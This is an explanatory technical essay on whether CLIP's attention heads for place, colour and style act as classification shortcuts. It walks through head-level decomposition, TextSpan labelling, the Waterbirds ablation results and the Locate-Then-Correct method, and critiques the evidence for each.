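# Whether CLIP's place, colour and style components act as shortcuts in zero-shot classification and under distribution shift

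## How CLIP classifies an image and how its score divides among attention heads

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Given a photograph and some candidate captions, it scores how well each caption fits, so it can classify images into almost any set of classes without labelled examples of them. The image network contains up to several hundred small units called attention heads. Some of these respond mostly to one property of a picture, such as where it was taken, its colours or its photographic style, whereas users usually want CLIP to name the object. The question is whether these heads push CLIP towards the wrong name, and whether that explains its failures on unusual images. Answering it requires understanding how CLIP computes a class score and what each head contributes to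 that score.

### Matching pictures to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. For breadth, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Nobody labelled the objects in the images, so CLIP learned only from what people had written alongside them. People write about beaches, seasons, sepia prints and holidays in Thailand as well as about birds, so an encoder that picks up place, colour and style should do better at the training task. It is therefore not very surprising that CLIP has attention heads for them.

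Each training step takes 32,768 of these pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each text. A learned matrix for each encoder (the projection) then maps these vectors into a shared space, where they are scaled to length 1. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss function compares each image's true caption with the other 32,767 captions, and each caption's true image with the other 32,767 images. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of all other pairings. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to predict the caption word by word, but this was slow. A simpler predictor that ignored word order learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard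 benchmark with 1,000 object classes) three times faster, and replacing word prediction with matching made this learning another four times more efficient.

In zero-shot classification, CLIP matches an image to text descriptions of the classes. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Radford and colleagues point out that this amounts to a linear classifier with no bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, level with the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Using the template instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5.

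The name CLIP also covers later models trained in a similar way. Much of the work on attention heads uses one of these, OpenCLIP, in versions trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's original CLIP to filter the pairs. These versions of OpenCLIP therefore depend partly on the original, since their training data reflects which pairs it scored as good matches.

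### The image vector as a sum

Some CLIP models use a convolutional network for images and others use a vision transformer. The transformer's output is the one that can be split neatly into contributions from attention heads. The transformer cuts the image into patches (256 of them in the model ViT-L/14) and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It adds one extra learned token, the class token, which ends up representing the image. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing token vectors. After the last layer, the projection matrix maps the class token into the space shared with text.

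Because every block only adds, the final image vector is the sum of a starting term and the projected outputs of every attention block and every MLP. The usual implementation of an attention block places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by one output matrix, which doesn't show each head's contribution separately. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives an equivalent form that splits the output matrix into one strip per head, so that the block's output is a sum of head outputs. Each head takes a weighted average of the tokens, with weights that depend on the image and add up to 1, and passes it through a fixed matrix. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) counts 384 head terms in each image vector.

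In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to study what heads do. A head's direct effect is the term it adds to the final vector. Its influence on the input of later layers is counted in those layers' terms instead. To measure how much a direct effect matters, they used mean-ablation, which replaces the term with its average over a dataset so that it no longer varies with the image, and checked how far accuracy fell. Replacing all the MLP terms of ViT-L/14 at once lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the terms of the early attention layers also had little effect, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy sharply. The 64 heads in these four layers, 16 per layer, build most of the vector directly, and Gandelsman et al. went on to label them.

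The sum must be adjusted because many CLIP models apply layer normalisation before the projection. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Division by the spread is not additive, so Gandelsman and colleagues run the image once, record its mean and spread, and absorb the scale into the projection matrix. They divide the remaining constant equally among the attention terms. The sum is then exact for that image, but the absolute size of any one head's term depends partly on the choice to divide the constant equally.

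A more serious limitation is that a component's direct effect can differ from the effect of removing it and letting the rest of the network respond. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) tested this with neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. They mean-ablated all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 in two ways. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they let every later layer respond to the ablation, but 29.6% when they removed only the part of the neurons' effect that flows through later attention heads straight to the output. They attribute the smaller loss from the more complete intervention to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing part. There is no obvious reason why this would not also happen with heads, so a head's direct effect is best read as describing its contribution to a particular score,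 and it does not predict what the network would have done without that head.

In CLIP's convolutional versions, the score can be split in a similar way among the heads of the final pooling layer, which is an attention layer. This split is less useful because the layer has few heads and, according to *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), each head mixes several concepts.

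### From the sum to the class margin

Take two classes, A and B, and call their text vectors a and b, both of length 1. Call the image vector M. The score of class A is the cosine similarity, the inner product of M and a divided by the length of M:

score(A) = ⟨M, a⟩ / ‖M‖

The class margin is the score of A minus the score of B. Since the inner product is linear, the two text vectors merge into a single difference d = a − b:

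margin = ⟨M, d⟩ / ‖M‖

Now put in the sum. Write c₁, c₂, … , cₙ for the outputs of the n heads, each already projected into the shared space, and r for everything else (the MLPs and the starting term):

margin = ( ⟨c₁, d⟩ + ⟨c₂, d⟩ + … + ⟨cₙ, d⟩ + ⟨r, d⟩ ) / ‖M‖

A head's share of the margin is therefore the inner product of its output with the difference between the two class vectors. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) start from the same quantity in *Debiasing CLIP* when they rank heads by their importance for a prediction. The divisor ‖M‖ is positive and the same for both classes, so it doesn't affect which class wins. It varies between images, however, so comparisons of the size of a head's share across images should include it. With more than two classes, CLIP picks A if A has a positive margin over every other class.

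Each head's share of the score depends on d, which depends on the classes and the wording of the prompt, so a head's effect on classification is defined only for a particular contrast. The same head output can favour "waterbird" over "landbird" and have no effect on the choice between "gull" and "tern".

The formula doesn't separate heads by topic. A head that responds only to place adds its output to the same vector as a head that responds to wings and beaks, and the class score is computed from the total. Suppose the bird stays the same and the scene behind it changes from water to land. The place head's output changes by some vector, and its share of the margin changes by the inner product of that vector with d. The change therefore affects the margin only if it has a component along d, and even a large change at right angles to d has no effect. In ViT-L/14 the shared space has 768 dimensions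 and d is one direction in it, so a head's output can vary in many ways without changing the margin.

Finding a specialised place head is therefore weak evidence that CLIP relies on the scene to choose between two classes. TextSpan, the algorithm Gandelsman and colleagues use to label heads, finds the text descriptions that best explain how a head's output varies across all directions, whereas the margin between two classes depends on variation in only one. A head with a pure place label may be harmless for a given pair of classes. A model with no specialised place head could still rely heavily on the scene if the outputs of heads that mostly respond to objects also shift a little with the background, all in the same direction.

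Some heads also make the model perform worse on average. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a ViT-B model one at a time and measured performance on a retrieval task. In some cases, removing a single head improved performance, raising mean recall by up to 1.2%.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic. Only two heads contribute to the margin, and all other terms are zero. The image shows a waterbird, the classes are "waterbird" and "landbird", and a positive margin means CLIP classifies the image correctly. The object head contributes +0.020 whatever the background. The place head contributes +0.015 when the bird is on water and −0.025 when it is on land.

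| Share of the margin (invented) | Bird on water | Bird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Object head | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Place head | +0.015 | −0.025 |
| Margin | +0.035 | −0.005 (error) |
| Margin with the place head at its mean, −0.005 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

The object head contributes equally to the correct label's score in both pictures, but CLIP still gets the second one wrong. Small differences in similarity can change the probabilities substantially because CLIP first multiplies similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a margin of +0.035 gives "waterbird" a probability of about 97%, and a margin of −0.005 gives it about 38%.

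Mean-ablating the place head replaces its two values with their average, which is −0.005 if half the pictures in the dataset show water and half show land. Both margins become +0.015, so the error disappears. But the ablation also removes the head's help when the background matches the bird, and the bird on water loses more than half its margin. If that bird were small or blurred, with an object share of only +0.003, CLIP would classify it correctly on water before the ablation (+0.018) and wrongly after it (−0.002).

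Mean-ablation replaces a head's varying contribution with a constant, so its effect also depends on which dataset the mean is taken over. If the dataset contained only land scenes, the place head's average would be −0.025, and ablating the head would push every picture towards "landbird" by the same amount, including those on water. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Yeo and colleagues found no difference in their experiments when they set heads to zero instead of to their mean.

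### What makes a cue a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ from it systematically. Its standard example is a network that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Either was enough to classify the training images, as was the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

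A cue is any property of the image other than the object to be named. For CLIP's heads, a cue is a shortcut if it meets two conditions, one about the model and one about the data. It must change the class score while the object stays the same, and its link with the class must fail in the test data. A sea background that raises the score for "gull" meets the first condition, but in ordinary photographs of gulls it is good evidence, so it does not meet the second. Scrambling every background in a test set can meet the second condition, but this does not lower a model's accuracy if the background never affected its scores.

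Distribution shift is the difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested on. It is fairly easy to identify for a network trained on one labelled dataset, but much harder for a model trained on 400 million web images, which almost certainly include unusual scenes such as a cow on a beach. Radford and colleagues suggest that zero-shot results on some standard benchmarks measure robustness to shift more than the ability to take on new tasks.

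### Waterbirds

Much of the argument depends on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to contain a shortcut and described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird, and sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes became "waterbird", and everything else became "landbird". Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water or land background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

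The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In both sets, each class is split evenly between water and land, so the background does not indicate the bird's class.

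Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group, so Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A ResNet-50 they trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The gap is so wide partly because they weight the average by each group's share of the skewed training set, where mismatched birds are rare.

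Zero-shot CLIP never trains on Waterbirds' 95-to-5 split, so that split cannot cause any background effect it shows. Yeo and colleagues chose the dataset partly because any bias that appears was already in the model, presumably from its web data. Each bird was pasted onto only one background, so the waterbirds on land are different individuals from the waterbirds on water, and a difference in accuracy between the two groups is an average over different birds. With thousands of test images and backgrounds assigned without regard to the bird, such a difference is probably good evidence that the scene affects the score. It is still less direct than the comparison in the invented example, where the same bird appears in different scenes.

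### Three meanings of "location"

Waterbirds tests place as a cue, but the literature on heads uses the word "location" in at least three senses. The first is geography, or where on Earth someone took the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues label head 11 in layer 21 of ViT-L/14 "Geo-locations", and its descriptions include "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". The second is the kind of scene. Head 2 in layer 22 is labelled "Locations", and its descriptions include "Urban subway station" and "Cozy home interior", which could be anywhere in the world. The third is position in the frame, which is the cue in the stars-and-moons network. Gandelsman and colleagues also use this sense when they split the image vector by "image locations" to find which patches contribute to a score.

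Waterbirds deliberately varies the scene but not the country, although a scene such as a bamboo forest can also suggest a part of the world. To improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads they had annotated as "geolocation" together with those they had annotated as "image-location", so the gain cannot be credited to either set alone. The term "place cue" is best kept for geography and scene, not position in the frame, because a head that responds to lakes may not respond to whether the lake is on the left.

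## The view that place, colour and style heads act as shortcuts

The suspicion that CLIP confuses an object with its surroundings predates the work on attention heads. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to label every position in an image separately and compared the result with the true outlines of the objects. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of outlined photographs, the overlap was only 16.4%, against 50.8% for a version of CLIP they modified to group related parts of an image. They argue that a model with so little information about where an object is will easily confuse it with the background, and so can learn false links between a class and its usual surroundings. This is a reason to expect shortcuts, but it doesn't show which part of the network produces them.

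Gandelsman and colleagues, in work presented as a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, suggested that the heads that respond mainly to place, colour or style may act as shortcuts. On this view, a different background can change CLIP's answer because it changes what the place heads add to the class scores. If so, deleting the place heads' contribution should correct errors that the scene causes, without any retraining, which is easy to test.

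For this to work, the heads must have a large direct effect on the final vector. In ViT-L/14 the direct effects come mostly from the last four attention layers, and Gandelsman and colleagues found the same pattern in two other OpenCLIP models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14. Mean-ablating all the MLP terms lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14. Nearly all of the useful direct effect of these late layers comes from the image patches, since removing what the class token passes to itself lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by only 0.9 points. A cue that directly affects the score must therefore pass mainly through a few dozen heads, few enough for a person to read the labels for all of them.

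### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan produces those labels for one head at a time, using two inputs. The first is the head's output on each of K images, represented as vectors h₁, … , h_K in the space that images and text share. The second is a pool of candidate descriptions, which CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors in the same space.

To build the pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short descriptions that could apply to almost any image, giving examples such as "Warm indoor scene" and "An image with cold green tones". After looking at the first results, they asked for more descriptions of the kinds that had turned up, such as colours and letters, for a total of 3,498. The pool was therefore weighted towards some properties before the final labelling. This probably makes the colour labels more fine-grained, but it could also make colour look more prominent than it is.

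The aim is to find a short list T of descriptions that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in the head's output. If h̄ is the average output and Proj_T is the projection onto the directions of the listed descriptions, the explained variance is

V(T) = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Proj_T(hₖ − h̄)‖²

There is no formula for the best list, so TextSpan builds one greedily. It first projects every description onto the space that the head's outputs span, so that directions the head never uses don't count. Then it repeats four steps:

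1. For each description, take the inner product with the head's output on every image, and compute how much this number varies across the images.
2. Add the description with the largest variance to the list, and call its vector r.
3. Remove the part of each output that lies along r, replacing h with h − (⟨h, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r.
4. Remove the part along r from every description in the pool in the same way.

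The last step keeps near-duplicates from filling the list. Suppose the pool contains "a sandy beach" and "a sunny coast", and TextSpan picks the first. Most of the second vector points the same way, so little of it remains, and TextSpan will probably not pick it next. The top description is the safest guide to what a head does, because each later one is chosen by what remains of its vector after the earlier subtractions. By fifth place there have been four subtractions, and the remainder may no longer correspond well to the sentence as written.

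To check that the lists capture what CLIP uses, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of every head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and mean-ablated everything else. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Ablating the MLPs alone accounts for about 1.1 points of that loss, so the projection seems to reduce accuracy very little.

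This is less impressive than it sounds, however. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that each head of ViT-L/14 writes its output through a matrix of rank 64, so the output varies within only about 64 of the 768 dimensions. Any 60 independent directions inside that space cover nearly all of it, whatever the sentences mean. The comparison between pools is better evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues tried list lengths from 10 to 60, and at every length the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, written to fit the ImageNet classes, did better still with short lists but about the same with 60. Sentences are therefore a good way to describe these heads, but the accuracy figure doesn't confirm any particular label.

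### Heads for place, colour and style

The table gives examples from ViT-L/14, where L21.H11 means head 11 in layer 21. The descriptions come from the top five for each head.

| Head | Cue | Two of its descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | Geography | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada"; "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L22.H13 | Geography | "Image taken in Thailand"; "Picture taken in the Netherlands" |
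| L22.H2 | Scene | "Urban park greenery"; "Tranquil boating on a lake" |
| L23.H3 | Scene | "Bustling city square"; "Modern airport terminal" |
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Image with a red color" |
| L21.H9 | Colour | "Photograph with a blue color palette"; "Image with a purple color" |
| L20.H12 | Style | "Photo with grainy, old film effect"; "Detailed illustration" |
| L23.H13 | Style | "Surreal digital collage"; "Collage of vintage magazine clippings" |

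The geography and colour labels are the most convincing. The top five descriptions for L21.H11 and for L22.H13 all name a place on Earth, and the top five for L21.H9 are all about colour. Both properties also appear in several heads. L21.H1 shares three of its five descriptions with L22.H13, and the descriptions for L21.H0 and L22.H10 are almost all colours and tints.

Style is harder to assign to particular heads. The other three descriptions for L20.H12 are a beach sunset and the numbers 10 and 5. A second head, L21.H12, has the same old-film description at the top of its list, followed by botanical close-ups and a laptop. L23.H13 is more consistent, although its top description, "Photo taken in a museum", refers to a place. The descriptions for the colour head L22.H11 include "Sepia-toned photograph" and "High-contrast black and white", which are photographic styles as much as colours.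 Ablating the colour heads would therefore also remove some of CLIP's information about style.

The published labels for texture also contain a mistake. In the main text, Gandelsman and colleagues assign texture to L23.H12, with descriptions such as "Artwork with pointillism technique" and "Image with houndstooth patterns". Their appendix lists the same five descriptions in the same order under L22.H0. Two heads are unlikely to produce identical lists, so one of the positions is presumably wrong, and a researcher who wanted to ablate the texture head would have to run TextSpan again to find it. The pool of descriptions also contains errors. The top one for L20.H3 is "Intrica wood carvingte", apparently a garbled version of "intricate wood carving".

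Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels against images. They first retrieved the images on which a head's output best matched its top description, and these mostly showed what the description named. They also compared images using a single head's output instead of the full vector. For the same starting image, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects and a counting head returned pictures of two objects. These checks are qualitative, but they make it unlikely that the labels are an accident of wording.

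One of their examples suggests that a place head can respond to objects as well as backgrounds. A head's output is a sum over image patches, so they could map which patches pushed it towards a given description. For L22.H13 and "Photo taken in Paris, France", these were the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. In many photographs, a landmark is the object to be classified, so ablating this head could remove legitimate evidence about the class along with the background cue.

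A method that uses no images gives some independent support. TextSpan's labels depend on which pictures the researcher feeds in, and *From Weights to Concepts* avoids this by analysing each head's weight matrix directly. It splits the matrix into pairs of singular vectors, one direction the head reads from and one it writes to, and describes each output direction as a combination of a few phrases. In L22.H7, the phrases for the strongest direction describe late December, winter clothes and bare winter trees. TextSpan's list for the same head starts with a winter wonderland, spring blooms and autumn leaves, so both methods indicate that this head tracks the season. The weights also yield separate directions for locations, backgrounds and colours. However, both methods use CLIP's text encoder to name directions, so they would share any errors it introduces.

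A head can be correctly labelled and still not matter for classification. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with consistent descriptions matter in six CLIP models. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers, had ChatGPT name the common theme of each head's top five descriptions, and counted how many of the five fitted the theme according to all three language models used as judges. Switching off the heads that scored five reduced accuracy on standard benchmarks more than switching off the same number of other heads chosen at random, averaged over five draws.

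For ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, switching off the consistent heads lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 42.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead ordinary classifiers, and from 87.1% to 82.2% on ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other renditions. Switching off the heads with scores of zero or one lowered it by less than a point on either set. So heads with clear labels do affect class scores, as the view requires, but on balance they help on shifted images. The consistent heads include ones for animals and people, though, so this experiment can't separate the contribution of place or colour from that of objects. Madasu and colleagues nonetheless conclude from tests of social bias that the same heads carry spurious correlations. The same model's accuracy also fell from 26.4% to 16.4% on Country-211, where the task is to name the country in a photograph, but there the place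 is the correct answer and not a shortcut.

### The Waterbirds ablation

Gandelsman and colleagues tested this view directly on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They labelled each head's role by hand from its TextSpan descriptions, then ablated all the heads labelled "geolocation" or "image-location". The second label could mean position in the frame, but their project page calls the two sets "geo-location and location", and they also use "Locations" for L22.H2, the head with the park and the subway station. The ablated heads were therefore most likely those for geography and scene.

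As a control, they ablated ten randomly chosen heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best of the five results. The table shows worst-group accuracy in each condition.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Place heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points for ViT-L/14, a large gain for a change that involves no training, and by 11.9 and 6.1 points for the other two models. ViT-H/14, the largest model, had the lowest worst-group accuracy before and after the change, so its greater size did not prevent errors caused by the background. Average accuracy also rose, from 76.7% to 83.8% for ViT-B/16, from 73.1% to 84.2% for ViT-L/14 and from 77.0% to 84.1% for ViT-H/14.

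The results for the four groups are more informative than the worst group alone. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the ablation.

| Group (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

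Accuracy rose in every model for birds on the wrong background and fell in four of six cases for birds on the matching background. The largest loss was 7.5 points, for waterbirds on water in ViT-H/14. This is roughly what one would expect if the place heads had been raising accuracy when the background matched the bird and lowering it otherwise.

Accuracy improved for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in all three models, which a general shift towards one class cannot explain. If the ablation had moved every margin by a similar amount towards "landbird", it would have raised accuracy on landbirds on water, and so worst-group accuracy in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but it could only have lowered accuracy on waterbirds. The ablation must therefore have reduced the influence of something that differs between the two backgrounds. This is stronger evidence for the view than the headline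 gain, and probably the best evidence for it.

The ablation removed only about half of the background's effect, however. In the unaltered ViT-L/14, landbirds scored 47.1 points lower on water than on land, and after the ablation they scored 22.0 points lower. The corresponding gap for waterbirds fell from 26.9 to 14.3 points. Either the background also reaches the score through heads without a place label, or it changes what the remaining heads encode about the bird.

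Gandelsman and colleagues describe the intervention as mean-ablation in the main text but as setting the direct effects to zero in the caption for average accuracy, so it is unclear which they used. For ViT-B/16, the reported average accuracy of 76.7% before the ablation is also inconsistent with the group results. Half the test images of each class have a water background and half a land background, so the group results imply an accuracy of 74.8% for waterbirds and 70.9% for landbirds, and the overall average must lie between the two. The average after the ablation has the same problem. The averages for ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 fit their group results, so the error seems to affect only the smallest model.

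### How much of the gain belongs to place

The headline result is harder to interpret because random ablations also raised worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. In ViT-L/14, the best random ablation raised it by 10.0 points, which is 40% of the gain from ablating the place heads. In ViT-B/16, the best one raised it by 6.7 points, more than half of the 11.9-point gain from ablating the place heads. None of the random ablations helped in ViT-H/14. Subtracting the best random gain leaves about 15 points specific to the place heads in ViT-L/14, 5 in ViT-B/16 and 6 in ViT-H/14.

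These figures could be too low. Reporting the best of five random draws instead of their average makes the control look better than a typical draw. Some of the draws may also have included place heads. If ten of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 were place heads, a random draw of ten from those 64 would contain one or two of them on average. The control results also cover only the worst group, so we can't tell whether the best random draw weakened the influence of the background or only shifted every margin towards "landbird".

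They could also be too high, because Gandelsman and colleagues don't state how many place heads they ablated. If there were twenty, a control with ten heads is too weak, since removing more heads can be expected to change the scores more. A better control would match the number of heads, report the average and spread of many draws for all four groups, and include sets of heads with other clear labels, such as counting or letters. The experiment is fairly good evidence that heads with place labels contribute to errors on Waterbirds, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

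The choice of classes may also have contributed to this result. Assuming the prompts used the dataset's own class names, the two texts differ mainly in the words "water" and "land". The difference between their vectors, which determines each head's share of the margin, then probably has a sizeable component that separates water scenes from land scenes, whether or not a bird is present. Few real classification tasks have class names that mention a background. A place head that matters a lot for separating "waterbird" from "landbird" might matter much less for two species whose names don't refer to a landscape.

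An ablated head with a place label might have encoded only the scene, or it might have responded to particular combinations of scene and bird. Yeo and colleagues found components of the second kind on Waterbirds, and a TextSpan label cannot distinguish them from the first. Either kind would produce errors on birds on mismatched backgrounds, but ablating the second kind would also remove information about the bird.

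### From place to colour and style

The experiment tested only place heads. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled colour and style heads and used colour heads to retrieve similar images, but they did not ablate either kind to see whether CLIP made fewer errors. The claim that colour and style heads act as shortcuts therefore rests on an analogy with place heads. All three kinds add to the same vector in the same way, so colour and style heads should also be able to change a class margin.

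The analogy has some merit, since a yellow tint will affect the choice between two classes whenever the colour heads' response to it has a component along the difference between the classes' text embeddings. Such a component seems very likely for "lemon" and "lime", but there is no obvious reason to expect a large one for most pairs of classes. The labels don't show how large it is, so someone would have to measure it, or change the colours of an image while keeping the object fixed.

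Work on adapting CLIP to particular tasks suggests that irrelevant properties interfere more generally. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment* (2024) breaks the outputs of individual units such as heads into their main components, amplifies those relevant to the task and damps the rest. It reports performance on par with fine-tuning (retraining the model on the task) across 70 combinations of model and dataset. We would expect this if CLIP's vector contained many properties that dilute the class score. But amplifying useful components could account for much of the improvement, and a diluted score is a milder fault than one that favours the wrong class.

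Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge two limits, the first being that they measured only direct effects. An early layer may detect a blue background and pass that information to later heads that nobody would label as place or colour heads. Deleting the place heads' direct contribution does not remove this indirect effect, which could explain part of the gap that remained on Waterbirds. They later studied indirect effects for individual neurons and described each neuron's effect as a combination of a few texts.

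The second limit is that many heads have no clear role. For example, the top descriptions for L22.H9 include food, soap bubbles, a music performance and an embrace, and those for L20.H2 include a police car, Laos and an alpine chalet. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: a head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a coherent role only in combination. The last possibility is the biggest problem for the view, because a group of heads could then carry information about the scene even if none of them had a place label, and an ablation that selects heads by their labels would miss that group.

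## The view that head labels do not identify what causes the errors

Some researchers accept that CLIP's heads specialise but doubt that a head's label shows whether it contributes to an error. TextSpan labels describe a head's output over a broad set of images, usually ImageNet. An error on Waterbirds, however, depends on which heads raise the wrong class's score when the bird and the background conflict, and these might include a head labelled "animals".

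Yeo and colleagues make the most developed case for this view. They argue that labelling heads by hand is laborious and often inconclusive, since two people can interpret the same five descriptions differently. Their alternative, Locate-Then-Correct, selects heads by their effect on predictions and uses no labels. It appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists a version for 2026 under the title *Locate then Correct*.

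### Selecting heads by their effect on the margin

The method uses only images whose background conflicts with the class, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. CLIP gets some of these right and some wrong, and the method compares the two sets in four steps:

1. For each image, compute every head's share of the class margin, and record only the head with the largest share.
2. For each head, compute the fraction of wrongly classified images in which it came top, and the same fraction for correctly classified images.
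3. Subtract the second fraction from the first. Heads with a clearly positive difference are candidates for ablation.
4. Heads with a clearly negative difference are the class heads, which the method will strengthen.

The reasoning is that the background in these images always favours the wrong class, so whether CLIP is right probably depends on whether the heads that respond to the bird outweigh the background. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the margin in step 1 favours the true class or the predicted one. The argument works only if the head recorded for a wrongly classified image is the one that pushed hardest towards the wrong answer.

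Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A comes top in 60% of misclassified images and 10% of correctly classified ones, head B in 10% and 60%, and head C in 30% of both. The method would ablate A and strengthen B. Because C comes top equally often in both sets, the method would leave it alone, even though it often dominates the score. Yeo and colleagues report some of this overlap in ViT-B/16, where one head in the last layer scores fairly high on both sets. To exclude noise, they ignore differences smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of heads that came top in at least one image.

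Restricting the comparison to conflicting images matters a great deal for the smallest model, ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues used all images instead, the method mixed up the two kinds of head in this model and strengthened the wrong ones, and worst-group accuracy was 15% rather than 73.3%. The selected heads did not change in ViT-L/14, and ViT-H/14 lost only two points.

Finding the conflicting images requires labels for both the bird and the background. Yeo and colleagues located the heads with 240 such images from a set of 4,795. They call this the validation set, but its size and its 5% share of conflicting images match the Waterbirds training set. The method changes no weights, so it is not training in the usual sense, but it uses information about the benchmark that TextSpan lacks. The amount needed seems small, since fewer than 50 images were enough to find the best heads for some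 models.

### Strengthening the class heads

After mean-ablating the heads associated with errors, Locate-Then-Correct amplifies what the class heads contribute. Yeo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds in short phrases. For each pair of phrases, they subtract one text vector from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. They then replace the output z of each class head with

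z + ⟨z, u⟩ u

which doubles the part of the output that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. As before, let d be the difference between the two class vectors. The head's share of the margin, before division by the length of the image vector, changes from ⟨z, d⟩ to

⟨z, d⟩ + ⟨z, u⟩ ⟨u, d⟩

If u points the same way as d, the share doubles. The method repeats this for every pair of phrases, each time starting from the output it has already modified, so the effects of similar directions compound. Three identical directions would multiply the relevant part by eight. A correct but weak signal about the bird can therefore become much stronger.

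The directions may not describe only birds. The prompt is meant to elicit true visual differences between the two kinds of bird, but the preprint's example phrase pair is "water background" and "land background". A direction built from that pair would strengthen any response the class heads still have to the scene.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for each part of the method.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
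|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablation alone | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening alone | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
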